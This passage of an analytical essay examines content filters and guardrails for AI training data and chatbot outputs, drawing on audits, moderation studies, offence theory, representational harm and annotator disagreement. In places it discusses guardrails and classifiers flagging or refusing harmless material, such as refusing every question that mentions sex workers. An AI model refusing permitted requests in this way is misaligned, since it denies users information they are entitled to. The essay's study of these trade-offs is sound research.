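The annotators are a larger source of uncertainty. They were two students of the same subject working on the same project, and the form prompted them to consider the possible downsides of removal. Stranisci and colleagues accept that two people can't represent how judgments of harm vary across cultures and groups. They claim only that two are enough to show the direction of the disagreement, which seems fair. The percentages aren't reliable estimates for Common Crawl, let alone for the public's view of it.

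### Different samples, opposite results

In other studies, people mostly agreed with the systems, whereas the audit's annotators would have removed 11.5% of what the filters flagged. For *Towards Safer Pretraining*, two experts labelled 491 web pages and judged that 80% of the pages Perspective API flagged were toxic. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) applied the written labels of the social network Bluesky to 1,000 posts that it had already moderated, and judged 83.7% of them unsafe.

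Harmful material was far more common in these samples to begin with. Most of the experts' pages came from about 50,000 that a language model had picked out of a million as possibly harmful. The Bluesky sample was balanced across nine labels, three of which human moderators assign, so people had already reviewed about a third of the posts.

The share of a system's flags that are mistakes depends heavily on how much of the sample is harmful, even when the system's error rates stay the same. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested moderators on items of which about half were harmful. Gemma-2-9B, a general-purpose language model, flagged 27.2% of the harmless items and 92.5% of the harmful ones, so about 23% of its flags would be mistakes. Majumdar and colleagues judged only 2.7% of randomly chosen Bluesky posts unsafe. With the same error rates on a collection like that, 91% of Gemma's flags would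 be mistakes. Dedicated guardrails raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models in Hu's test, but the share of their flags that are mistakes would also rise where harm is rarer.

Majumdar and colleagues also asked whether a post fitted one of the platform's labels, whereas Stranisci and colleagues asked whether the annotator would remove the sentence. A person could agree that a photograph shows nudity and still want to keep it.

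In the Bluesky study, the researchers also ran a guardrail, Llama Guard 4, with its own harm taxonomy. They judged only 7% of the already moderated posts it flagged to be safe, compared with 91% of the random posts it flagged, which is almost exactly the audit's figure for guardrails. They also tested it on posts from verified organisations such as news outlets, universities and government bodies. It flagged 15.3% of these posts, all of which they had judged safe.

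## How annotators weigh representational harm against offence

Keep-or-remove verdicts show how often people disagree with a filter or guardrail, but not why. To find out why, Stranisci and colleagues asked their two annotators three questions about each of the 500 sentences: whether they would remove it, what harm could follow from keeping it, and what harm could follow from removing it. The annotators had to answer the first question with a yes or a no, and could answer the other two in their own words or skip them.

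The researchers chose this design because people disagree so much about which texts are toxic. An annotator asked only whether the sentence about scraping a wart is unpleasant may not think of readers who have warts, but the third question brings those readers to mind.

However, the questions are about which harm might occur, not how likely or serious it would be, so the answers don't show how the annotators weighed one harm against another. The questions also don't mention offence. An annotator who found a sentence disgusting could say so only by presenting the disgust as a harm, and none of the reasons in the paper mentions disgust, shock or embarrassment.

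### Reasons for removing and keeping

Two of the researchers each drafted a set of categories from the free-text answers. One of them then sorted all the answers, and the two settled on seven harms of keeping and seven of removing. The paper lists five of each, paired by subject:

| Subject | Reason to remove | Count | Reason to keep | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Sexualised commodification | 41 | Sex-worker visibility | 22 |
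| Race | Racialised objectification | 32 | Group representation | 37 |
| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Soft invitations to risky behaviour | 35 | Practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hate speech and discrimination | 14 | First-person testimony | 16 |

The paper describes these as counts of sentences, but the reasons to remove add up to 139, and the annotators' level of agreement implies that only about 121 sentences had at least one annotator who would remove them. Probably some sentences were counted more than once, or some annotators gave reasons to remove sentences they would keep. The table therefore indicates which harms the annotators thought of, but is a poor guide to how many sentences they would remove because of each harm.

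Practical information was the most common reason. The paper's example is the wart sentence, where an annotator feared that people with the condition would lose health information. By contrast, an annotator called an advertisement for cannabis gummies a "possible soft invitation" to use the drug. These two are easy to tell apart because the wart sentence explains something, while the advertisement is trying to sell a product. A harder case, which the paper prints without a coded reason, tells readers to turn off their antivirus software and firewall after downloading a cracked program. This is a practical instruction, but it also invites readers to expose their computers to infection.

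The paper's political example is a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners as voters. All three guardrails flagged it, but an annotator would keep it to avoid losing "some political points of view". The paper gives no example of slanted framing, though this sentence could serve as one. Whether a person sees a slant or a viewpoint may depend on that person's politics. Neither removing the sentence for its slant nor keeping it for its viewpoint depends on whether the accusation is true.

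The paper's example of racialised objectification is puzzling because the printed sentence doesn't mention race. In it, a young woman offers "a very exclusive service" to a courteous man. An annotator objected to "sexualization on a racial base". The paper gives no example of group representation. The drag-queen review would fit, as would a line about the hostile reception of a Black woman who sang about sex in the early 1970s. The annotators would also keep that line.

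There are no examples of hate speech or testimony either, though the same words can be both. If a man writes that his classmates called him a particular slur every day for a year, his sentence repeats the slur and also records the abuse.

### Similar advertisements, opposite verdicts

The sex-work examples are the hardest to reconcile, because both advertise escorts in polite language that is not explicit. "Our call girls in Hyderabad are professional, attractive and provide exceptional service" was to be kept, because without it some sex workers "could feel unrepresented". The other, which offered "a very exclusive service", was to be removed.

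The reasons would fit at least as well if they were swapped. The woman offering an exclusive service appears to speak for herself, whereas the Hyderabad advertisement was written by an agency and lists the women's looks and manners as features of a product. If commodification is a reason to remove anything, it is a reason to remove the Hyderabad advertisement.

The paper attributes every reason to "one annotator" without saying which, so each annotator may still have been consistent. If one objected to all such advertisements and the other would have kept them all, the contradiction is only a disagreement between them. If a single annotator gave both verdicts, the verdicts don't meet Rawls's standard that a considered judgment must hold across similar cases.

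### When offence justifies a restriction

Feinberg developed his tests for offence with criminal law in mind. Simpson, in *Regulating offense, nurturing offense*, quotes the principle that there is a good reason for a ban if it would probably prevent serious offence to other people and no equally effective means would be less burdensome. On this view, offence matters because it takes over a person's attention. Someone who has to cope with a revolting sight can't get on with work or leisure, and so loses some liberty.

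Even a good reason to ban offensive conduct can be outweighed, so Feinberg weighs the seriousness of the offence against the burden of a ban. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Liberalism, Toleration, and Freedom of Speech* (2023), the seriousness of an offence depends on its intensity, how long it lasts, how widely people feel it and how hard it is to avoid. The burden of a ban depends on how much the conduct matters to the person and to society, and on whether the person could do it at another time or place. His test cases take place on a crowded bus, where passengers can't easily get away. In a mild case, a passenger wears a shirt in clashing colours. In a severe one, mourners break open a coffin and smash the corpse's face with hammers.

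Under Feinberg's test, the Hyderabad advertisement would score low on seriousness, since a reader who dislikes it can close the page. Restricting it would also do little harm, because the agency can advertise elsewhere. The test therefore gives little reason either to ban the advertisement or to protect it.

Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, object that this test counts people's feelings whether or not they have good grounds for them. If enough people found beggars sufficiently irritating, the test could justify a ban on begging. Simester and von Hirsch would also require the conduct to be a wrong. A deliberate insult qualifies because people have a claim not to suffer demeaning treatment. Pomona College's *Feinberg on Offense Notes for April 5* lists a violation of someone's rights among Feinberg's own conditions, but Simester and von Hirsch argue that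 this condition excludes very little because he treats any offence without justification or excuse as a wrong.

Their objection applies with some force to toxicity classifiers. A model trained to predict whether readers will find a text toxic learns how people react, whatever their reasons. If many of the people who labelled its training data disliked reading about two men kissing, it would learn to flag love stories that include such a kiss.

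Simpson worries instead that legal rules against offence may teach people to take more offence, though he offers this as a conjecture. Chatbot refusals might have a similar effect on users, but showing that would require separate evidence.

### Accounts of representational harm

The annotators' main complaint about the sex-work advertisements was that they present women as goods. Feinberg's tests for offence don't cover this complaint, because a reader could find such an advertisement pleasant and still think less of women after reading it.

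In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues argue that a system causes representational harm when it helps reproduce a hierarchy that ranks some groups below others, and that the harm affects every member of the targeted group. They describe four forms: stereotyping, demeaning, erasing, and reifying, which means treating a group's boundaries as natural and fixed. Reducing one form can increase another. When the blogging site Tumblr banned adult content to deal with pornography, the ban also removed posts from queer and sex-positive communities.

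*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* distinguishes a system's acts from their effects. Stereotyping a group, insulting it or denying that it exists is an act, and the harm is that a hierarchy becomes further entrenched. The act needn't be hostile, since reducing a group to its physical attributes counts as demeaning. The Hyderabad advertisement could therefore qualify because of the word "attractive". The framework suits filters less well, because a deletion isn't a statement. The paper acknowledges a related problem, that erasure is hard to identify because it is often a lack of representation.

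*Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) proposes a third definition of representational harm, which is closer to offence because it includes effects on people's thoughts and emotions, such as stress from perceived danger or a changed view of their own identity. The annotator's concern that sex workers "could feel unrepresented" fits this definition. Such harm still differs from offence, which has to be felt, because a person's self-image can suffer without the person noticing.

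In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) criticise the common remedy of making a model's portrayals more accurate. The image searches for "doctor" that returned mostly men were roughly accurate for the United States at the time, so greater accuracy would not have removed the harm. Groups also change and disagree about themselves, so it is unclear whose description a model should match.

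Engelmann and Susser propose using the political theorist Nancy Fraser's standard of "parity of participation", under which social arrangements should let all adults deal with one another as peers. A group seeking recognition must show that prevailing values deny it equal standing, and the remedy must not lower the standing of anyone else, inside or outside the group. Sex workers could argue that deleting every mention of their trade marks it as shameful. Other women could reply that advertisements for sex work lower the standing of women in general.

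Fraser's standard clarifies that dispute without settling it, and Engelmann and Susser accept that people have to debate such cases in public. But an agency's sales copy seems a poor way to give sex workers equal standing. A sex worker's own account of the job would do more, and a filter that searches for sexual words might delete both texts.

### Training data without readers

Almost nobody reads a training corpus, so offence is a weak reason to delete text from it. But a model can still learn a stereotype from that text, or learn too little about a group if a filter deletes mentions of that group. On these theories, developers should give much more weight to stereotypes and erasure than to offence when they filter data.

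The first step mostly holds, though a few people, including annotators, do read parts of a corpus. Feinberg also recognised "profound offence", which the mere idea of something can cause. One of his examples is the offence an elderly survivor of a Nazi death camp feels when American Nazis march through town. Someone could feel this kind of offence on learning that a company had trained a model on racist jokes. Feinberg doubted that such feelings could justify punishing harmless conduct that nobody witnesses. He argued that anyone who wants to punish it must either show that it passes the ordinary tests for offence or admit to enforcing morality where there is no one to protect.

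In another of his cases, included in MIT OpenCourseWare, women working at a mine found that someone had bored peepholes into the wall of their shower room. The peepholes wronged the women even before they were discovered. Similarly, intimate photographs or medical details in a corpus can wrong the people they concern even if nobody is offended. The argument from absent readers therefore removes the objection that such material causes offence, but not the more serious objection that it wrongs the people it concerns.

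The second step needs evidence. Stranisci and colleagues suggest that sex-work advertisements could teach a model to associate women with sex work. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Experiments on deleting training data have had mixed results, better for unsafe images than for abusive text.

Outputs do have readers, so offence matters again, but whether they offend depends on the request. An escort advertisement may shock a parent who asked for a bedtime story but not a researcher who asked how agencies write them. A guardrail that ignores the request treats both cases the same.

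Representational harm matters at least as much in outputs as in training data. On the speech-act account, the system entrenches a hierarchy when it produces the text. A guardrail can also add to erasure if it refuses every question that mentions sex workers. For Katzman and colleagues, which harm matters more depends on the setting. Developers of an image tagger for social media might drop risky labels to avoid demeaning anyone, while those building one for blind users might decide that leaving people out is worse than occasionally mislabelling them.

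### Free speech and blocked answers

Blocking an answer also raises a question of free speech, especially for political viewpoints. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, asks whose rights a restriction on chatbots might infringe. The model has the weakest claim, because a right to speak protects a speaker's interests and, on a common philosophical view, current models have no interests.

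Users have a better claim, because free speech includes the right to receive information. When the US government refused a visa to the Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel, the Supreme Court acknowledged that this limited the rights of Americans who wanted to hear him. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes that a restriction needs adequate justification if listeners want the speech, even when the speaker has no constitutional rights. Eugene Volokh and colleagues argue that a law against AI output on abortion or climate change would keep users from seeing arguments relevant to their political choices.

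Others reply that the same right can support regulation. If citizens have a claim to be well informed, an unregulated market may not meet it, and the state might have to limit misinformation or require chatbots to present opposing views fairly.

Developers may have rights too. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about what to display as expression. By the same reasoning, a developer that installs a guardrail is expressing its own values, and a law forbidding the guardrail would restrict the developer's speech. But Brown points out that the usual American test protects conduct that an audience would recognise as carrying a message, and a user may see no message in a chatbot's refusal to continue a sexual conversation.

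Most of these arguments are about limits on governments, but companies choose most guardrails. Some philosophers hold that a company that controls a public forum must also respect free expression. It is doubtful that a private chat counts as a public forum, though the argument is stronger if many people get their political information from a few models.

Writers whose pages a filter removes from training data have a weaker complaint, since the pages stay online. Brown argues that hiding a social media post can frustrate its author as much as deleting it, because people speak in order to be heard. But most people who wrote web pages were not trying to address a chatbot's users.

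### A rule for weighing the two costs

If a developer can roughly estimate the harms of keeping and removing a text, they can use a simple rule to decide when to remove it. Let p be the probability that the text would do harm if it stayed. Let Ck be the harm from keeping a harmful text, and Cr the harm from removing a text that has some value. The expected harm of keeping the text is p × Ck.

In the simpler case, removal costs something only when the text is harmless. The cannabis advertisement is like this: if it would lead people into danger, its deletion is no loss. The expected cost of removal is then (1 − p) × Cr, and the developer should remove the text when

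p × Ck > (1 − p) × Cr

p > Cr / (Cr + Ck)

If Ck is 10 and Cr is 5, the cutoff is 5/15, or about 0.33.

Testimony works differently. The man's sentence about his classmates is worth keeping as a record even if it also teaches a model the slur. Removal costs Cr whether or not the text is harmful, so the developer should remove it only when

p × Ck > Cr

p > Cr / Ck

With the same numbers, the cutoff rises to 0.5. The first rule would remove a text with a 40% chance of doing harm, while the second would keep it. If Cr rose to 10, the first cutoff would be 0.5 and the second would be 1, so no probability of harm could justify deleting the testimony under the second rule.

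The first rule also roughly shows what a developer assumes by deleting everything a filter flags. The audit's annotators would remove 11.5% of flagged sentences. If that is the share that are harmful, blanket deletion makes sense only if keeping a harmful sentence is at least 7.7 times as bad as losing a harmless one (0.885 / 0.115). If the share is 25%, the ratio falls to 3. Both ratios are rough because an annotator's verdict reflects not only how harmful a sentence is but also what would be lost by deleting it.

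A classifier's score can't simply stand in for p, since a quoted slur may score as toxic while doing no harm.

The harm done by removing a text also depends on what else is in the data. A model learns almost nothing new about sex workers from the thousandth escort advertisement, but the only first-hand account of some abuse has no substitute. A developer could reasonably keep a few of the advertisements and delete the rest, so opposite verdicts on near-identical ones would do no damage. Opposite verdicts from a guardrail would be unfair, because two users who asked for the same thing would get different answers.

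The harms also fall on different people. Keeping the material harms the women whom a stereotype demeans (Ck), and removing it harms the sex workers who disappear from the data (Cr). Comparing the totals treats a gain for one group as compensation for a loss to another, which Fraser's standard would not always allow.

### Epistemic injustice

Stranisci and colleagues describe the loss of group mentions as "epistemic erasure" and put "epistemic injustice" in their title, but they define neither term. "Epistemic injustice" usually has the meaning the philosopher Miranda Fricker gave it in a 2007 book, a wrong done to someone as a knower. She described two main kinds. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a hearer to believe a speaker less than the speaker deserves, as when police officers doubt a witness because he is Black. In hermeneutical injustice, a gap in society's shared concepts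 leaves people unable to make sense of their own experience or explain it to others. For example, before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women had trouble naming what their bosses were doing to them.

The audit doesn't measure testimonial injustice, because it counts the people a sentence mentions rather than looking at who is speaking. If a filter deletes the drag-queen review, a model learns less about drag queens, but no one has disbelieved a drag queen. The Hyderabad advertisement is an agency's pitch, so deleting it doesn't dismiss any sex worker's testimony.

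Filtering out first-person testimony comes closer to testimonial injustice. Fricker also described a pre-emptive form of this injustice, in which nobody asks members of a distrusted group what they know. A filter that deletes survivors' accounts of abuse before any model can learn from them has a similar effect but a different cause, since a blocklist matches a rude word regardless of who wrote it. The prejudice would have to come from the people who compiled the list or labelled the training data. A broader definition that also covered unfair rules might include such a filter, but the audit doesn't argue for that definition.

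Filtering could also cause hermeneutical injustice. If filters removed most of the text in which transgender people explain their lives, a model might lack the concepts they use, and people who relied on it might struggle to describe themselves. To show this, researchers would need to train models with and without the deleted text and compare what each could explain. The concepts would survive in the communities that use them and on the open web, so the harm would depend on how much people rely on models.

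The audit's evidence better fits "erasure", which research on representational harm uses to mean a failure to recognise that a group exists. The audit shows only a risk of erasure, because it recorded flags on sentences, not what any model had lost. The case for epistemic injustice in Fricker's sense rests mainly on the testimony category, which has a count of 16 and no published example.

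## Why human answers vary with the question and the person

The audit's annotators said whether they would remove a sentence, while the crowdworkers whose labels train toxicity classifiers usually answer a simpler question, such as whether a comment is obscene or threatening. A developer who deletes everything such a classifier flags assumes that anyone who calls a comment obscene also wants it removed.

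### Describing a comment and judging it

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules about dogs and a forum's comment policy. Each rule banned three features, and an item broke the rule if it had any of them. The forum, for example, banned comments that threatened someone, used obscene language, or were negative about race, religion or another sensitive characteristic.

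The team collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule. Twenty crowdworkers answered three yes-or-no questions about each item's features without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation whenever a worker said yes to at least one. Another twenty read the rule and said whether the item broke it, then which features justified their verdict. Nobody did both tasks for the same rule. Since the rule mentions only those three features, the two methods should give the same result.

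Workers' answers amounted to a violation more often when they listed features than when they judged directly whether the rule was broken. The share was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and under 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The two methods differed most on debatable items. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the workers disagreed, 63% received significantly different verdicts under the two methods.

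The result for comments matters most for moderation, but it is also the weakest. Only 3.5% of individual comments received significantly different verdicts, and chance alone could account for all of these because the team's test has a false positive rate of up to 5%. However, with 20 answers on each side, the test would also miss most small differences. The average over all 2,000 comments did differ reliably, so the effect on text is probably real but modest.

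Careless mistakes could explain part of the gap, but not all of it. A worker who lists features has three chances to say yes by mistake. If each answer has a 5% chance of being a careless yes, about 14% of clean items would end up as violations (1 − 0.95³). However, workers who knew the rule were also less likely to find 11 of the 12 individual features. Some of them may have been keeping their answers consistent, since it would be odd to pass a comment and then tick "obscene". But when workers assessed the features before giving a verdict, the verdicts did not change significantly.

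Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether the gap arose because people who read the rule knew more about the situation. Such context could matter, since a skirt that looks short for an office may look ordinary for a night out. In a third version of the study, workers listed features but knew what the list was for, such as deciding whether a comment was "respectful". The gap remained, and for comments it grew. About 10% of comments in this version received significantly different verdicts, more than chance would produce.

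The team's explanation is that people give the item the benefit of the doubt, because a wrong description is only a mistake, whereas a wrong verdict may harm somebody. The rule for weighing the harm of keeping against the harm of removing shows how this would work. Suppose a worker is 60% sure that a comment is obscene. If the worker minds both kinds of error equally when describing it, the cutoff is 50% and the answer is "obscene". If the same worker thinks wrongly flagging a comment is twice as bad as missing a violation, the cutoff for a violation is 2 / (2 + 1), or about 67%, so the worker can let the comment stay without contradicting the first answer. This explanation remains a hypothesis, because the experiment did not measure how bad workers thought each error was.

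Classifiers trained on feature answers also judge differently from those trained on direct verdicts. Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on each kind of answer, then tested them all against direct verdicts on new items. The models trained on feature answers were less accurate and reported more violations where people saw none. For comments, switching to direct verdicts raised accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model. However, the results for text varied so much between training runs that some of the statistical tests found no reliable difference.

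A classifier can also enlarge a small gap between labels. In a preliminary analysis, the two kinds of model differed by 13 to 15 points in how often they predicted a violation for comments that mentioned men or women, although the labels differed by less than 8 points on average. Thresholds may explain the increase. Suppose that 52% of workers imply a violation when they list features and 46% find one when they judge directly. With a threshold of 50%, this six-point difference would lead the first model to flag the comment and the second to pass it.

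So a toxicity classifier could be stricter than the people who labelled its training data. For example, the workers who labelled comments for Dolma's classifier were not asked which ones to delete. They would probably have deleted fewer than they labelled toxic, so even a classifier that copied their labels perfectly would flag too much by their standards. But a gap of under 8 points is far too small to explain why the audit's annotators would keep 88.5% of what the filters flagged.

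### Offensive but allowed

The gap is much wider when the first question is about offence. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, collected 2,310 comments from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. About 20 Americans judged each one, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents. They said whether the comment offended them and, separately, whether social media should allow it.

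Democrats and Republicans would each disallow 23% of the general political comments they found offensive, and independents would disallow 17%. These shares varied somewhat by subject. Republicans would disallow 26% of the comments about guns that offended them, and independents 14%. On abortion, Democrats would disallow 23% and the other two groups 21%.

If a filter perfectly predicted what would offend one of these groups and deleted all of it, at least 74% of the deletions would be wrong by that group's own standards. This is close to what Feinberg would expect, since he weighed offence against the value of the speech, and political argument is valuable even when it is rude. The figure may therefore not apply to other text, because people might be more willing to delete an insult that made no political point.

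### How many people want removal

In *Toxic Speech and Limited Demand for Content Moderation on Social Media*, Pradel, Zilinsky and colleagues (2024) asked 5,130 Americans what a platform should do with an invented post about gay people, billionaires or a truck driver with Christian bumper stickers. Each participant saw one post, which either opposed the group politely, insulted it, expressed intolerance ("go elsewhere, your kind is not welcome here") or threatened to punch its members in the face. The options were to leave the post alone, add a warning label, show it to fewer people, remove it or suspend the account.

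About 11% of participants wanted to remove the insulting post about gay people, and about the same share wanted to remove the intolerant one. Around half wanted the platform to do nothing about intolerant posts. When a post threatened gay people, about 25% wanted to remove it and another 27% wanted to suspend the account, so a bare majority chose one of the two strongest measures. For a similar threat against the Christian driver, the figures were 8% and 6%.

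The target of a post affected people's answers as much as its wording did. Averaged over all the posts in each experiment, 58% wanted some action when the subject was gay people, 36% when it was the Christian driver and 21% when it was billionaires. The sample was younger and more Democratic than the country, and Democrats generally wanted more moderation, so Pradel and colleagues think a balanced sample would have shown even less support. They repeated the experiment about gay people two weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter, to check whether the news had changed people's views, and got the same result.

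A later survey by some of the same researchers got very different results. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed a hateful post to 13,475 people in ten countries. Of these, 72.4% wanted to remove the post or suspend the account, 21.1% preferred a label or reduced visibility, and 6.9% would do nothing. The answers were similar whether the post attacked someone's ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation.

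Much of the change probably comes from the post, which called its targets "filthy animals" and said that "we are not doing enough to rid us of" them. The wording follows X's own example of a post that breaks its rules. The introduction may have contributed too, since respondents read that someone was attacking a person for belonging to a different group, whereas Pradel and colleagues left their participants to work out what a post was doing. The later survey also covered nine countries besides the United States, and support for removal was comparatively low in the United States. Because the surveys differed in all three ways, their results can't show whether opinion has moved since 2022.

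Both are consistent with an older experiment in which people's answers depended mostly on how severe the post was. In 2019, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, showed each of 2,622 people in Germany and the United States eight invented posts. The share who found a post very or extremely hateful ranged from 2% of Americans and 5% of Germans for "Women are just different from men" to more than 80% in both countries for a post saying that women should be killed. Many people supported deleting hateful posts, but few supported harsher penalties such as losing a job, even for extreme hate.

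Answers change again when the question is general. In *What People Want from Platforms Isn’t What Musk and Zuckerberg Are Selling*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2025) report that about four in five respondents across ten countries, and 63% of Americans, would ban speech that incites violence. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* adds that most people in democracies, including Americans, want platforms that reduce hate speech and abuse. These majorities are much larger than the 11% who would remove an intolerant post, probably because respondents who hear "hate speech" think of the worst examples rather than "your kind is not welcome here". That explanation seems more likely than people not meaning what they say.

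None of these surveys asked about training data or a chatbot's answers. Almost no one reads a training corpus, and leaving a page out of it doesn't take the page offline, so a person could without contradiction want a post deleted from a feed but kept in a dataset, or the reverse. The surveys still give developers some reason to doubt that the public wants every rude sentence removed, and fairly good reason to think it wants dehumanising ones removed.

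### How much personal traits explain

People give different answers even to the same question about the same text. In every country in the ten-country survey, those who put preventing harm ahead of free speech were much more likely to want removal. Among Pradel and colleagues' participants, Democrats were 45 points more likely than Republicans to want action against the intolerant post about gay people. They were also 21 points more likely to want action against an insult to the Christian driver, even though Christians lean Republican. This pattern seems to reflect a general difference in how much moderation people want more than loyalty to their own side.

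*PLURIHARMS*, by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), is the most detailed attempt to separate the effect of the person from the effect of the text. It contains 150 requests to a chatbot. A language model wrote 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, graded from harmless to plainly harmful, and an algorithm chose 150 of these versions, mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred Americans rated every chosen request for harm, from 0 (such as asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children). They also answered questions about their background, values, empathy and moral concerns.

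The topic of a request explained 27% of the variation in the ratings. People gave higher ratings to requests that software had linked to child harm, self-harm or crime, and lower ratings to those it had linked to psychological harm, social harm or cultural diversity. If people rate text about social groups in the same way, quick harm ratings will tend to understate representational harm.

Annotators' traits explained far less of the variation in ratings. Demographic and psychological measures accounted for 2.3%, or 6.9% when the researchers let the effect of one trait depend on another, so that education, for example, could matter more for people with certain values. Ratings were higher among people who had encountered more abuse online or used social media more, and lower among men, liberals and people with more education.

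Even these small effects are less certain than they look. The models for traits accounted for some requests being more harmful than others, but not for some people giving consistently higher ratings. They therefore treated each person's 150 ratings as independent evidence about the effect of, for example, education. The 15,000 ratings came from only 100 people, a small sample for estimating the effects of two dozen traits and combinations of traits.

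The political effect also changes direction between tasks. Liberals gave these requests lower harm ratings, whereas Democrats wanted more action against toxic posts. A developer who concluded from the first result that liberals are lenient would wrongly expect them to want less action against toxic posts. Politics seems to affect what people worry about rather than how strict they are in general.

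Ratings varied widely for requests in the middle and upper part of the range, such as one asking which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. A researcher, a worried parent and a person in crisis might all ask that. Age, gender, politics and answers to a personality questionnaire explain little of the disagreement. Some of it may be carelessness, but each person rated each request only once, so we can't tell how consistent they were. Some of it is stable, because language models predicted a person's later ratings better from that person's earlier ratings than from the group's average.

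All the raters in Li, Mire and colleagues' study lived in the United States, so it can't show how much moral judgments vary between cultures. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023) included 4,309 participants in 21 countries across eight regions. Each rated the offensiveness of about 35 texts on a five-point scale, then completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much a person cares about six moral concerns. Regions differed in what they found offensive, and two of the concerns, care for others and purity, accounted for part of the difference.

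A disagreement about purity is hard to settle by giving annotators more information, because someone who finds a sexual joke degrading in itself and someone who asks only whether it hurts anybody may agree on every fact about the joke. The study is better evidence for such regional patterns than for judgments of particular texts, because each of the 4,554 texts received only around 33 ratings, or about four per region.

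### What a majority vote hides

Datasets for training classifiers rarely have as many as 33 ratings per text. HateXplain, one of the four datasets that Hartmann and colleagues used to test commercial services, has three. Crowdworkers labelled each of its 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and developers usually train on the label with the most votes. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined the individual votes and found that the three workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts.

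Muhumuza and colleagues then looked at the 950 posts in the test data that workers disagreed about. For 405 of these (42.6%), nobody chose "normal", and the workers disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. The researchers take this as a sign that people draw the line between offence and hate in different places.

The other 57.4% may matter more for a removal decision. In those cases, at least one worker saw nothing wrong with a post that at least one other called offensive or hateful. A platform that removes only hate speech needs to know when workers disagree over whether a post is hateful or offensive, but a pretraining filter that deletes anything toxic would delete the post under either label. The filter loses the judgment of the worker who would have called the post normal when the label is decided by vote.

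The researchers also report that workers disagreed about 67.9% of the posts whose majority label was "offensive", compared with 50.5% for "hate speech" and 35.5% for "normal". Part of this difference is to be expected because "offensive" is the middle category, so a worker who is unsure about an offensive post can choose either a milder or a harsher label. For a normal post, the only other labels are harsher.

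The best evidence that workers disagree about standards, and not about what a post contains, comes from the words they highlighted to justify their labels. The researchers measured the overlap between two workers with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words both highlighted divided by the number at least one highlighted. If one worker marks four words and another marks three of the same four, the score is 0.75. Among pairs who split between "hate speech" and "offensive", 58.2% scored above 0.5, and some had marked exactly the same words.

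This makes carelessness a poor explanation for most, but not all, of the splits. Even a careless worker will highlight one obvious slur in a short post. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that, with three votes per post, a lone dissenter might have a different standard or have misread the post.

Majority labels discard disagreement among the workers. A post that two workers called hateful and one called offensive gets the same label as a post that all three called hateful. The team trained a classifier on majority labels and found that it was right about 80% of the time when the workers had agreed, 58% when they had not, and 69% overall. On posts that split the workers between hate and offence, its wrong answers were also confident, with an average probability of 71%. Two ways of training on the individual votes reduced that confidence but did not make the classifier more accurate.

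The fall in accuracy is less serious than it sounds, because nobody could score well on posts that split the workers two to one. The label being predicted was nearly a matter of chance. When two workers say "hate speech" and one says "offensive", the study counts "hate speech" as correct, so one of the three workers chosen at random would be correct only 67% of the time. The classifier scored 59.5% on these posts, which is not much worse than its own labellers would have done.

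### Disagreement within a community

Outsiders may disagree about the reclaimed slur "dyke" in the drag-queen review because they don't know how lesbians use the word. If so, developers might resolve the disagreement by asking people who do know. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested whether members of a community agree with one another.

The researchers chose 100 posts, mostly from Twitter, for each of three slurs: the n-word, "bitch" and an anti-gay slur they call the f-word. Each slur's annotators belonged to the group it targets. For each post, they said whether the word was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and what kind of reclaiming it showed, if any. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech, once assuming the author belonged to the group and once assuming the author did not.

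Agreement was low throughout, with overall Krippendorff's alpha scores of 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for "bitch". These appear to be averages over all seven questions, including an optional one that few people could answer consistently. The table gives the scores for the three questions closest to a removal decision.

| Slur | Is it derogatory? | Report, if a member wrote it | Report, if an outsider wrote it |
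|---|---|---|---|
| F-word | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| "Bitch" | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| N-word | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 |

Alpha, like Cohen's kappa, can be low when one answer is rare, so the negative score for posts in which outsiders use the n-word does not necessarily mean that Black annotators disagreed. The score would be similar if nearly all of them wanted to report nearly all of these posts. The low scores for posts by group members are harder to explain this way.

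Annotators were generally less willing to report a post containing the n-word or the f-word when they assumed that a member of the group the slur targets had written it. The author's identity made less difference when they thought the post was derogatory. For the n-word, Perspective API, which doesn't take the author into account, came much closer to annotators' judgments of posts by outsiders. On average, its score differed by 0.14 from the share of annotators who would report a post if an outsider had written it, and by 0.42 from the share who would report it if a Black person had.

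Much of the disagreement came from missing context. One person took a post about women who want "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Several posts with the f-slur turned out to be about cigarettes. Annotators would have had to guess less if they had known the author, the audience and the rest of the conversation.

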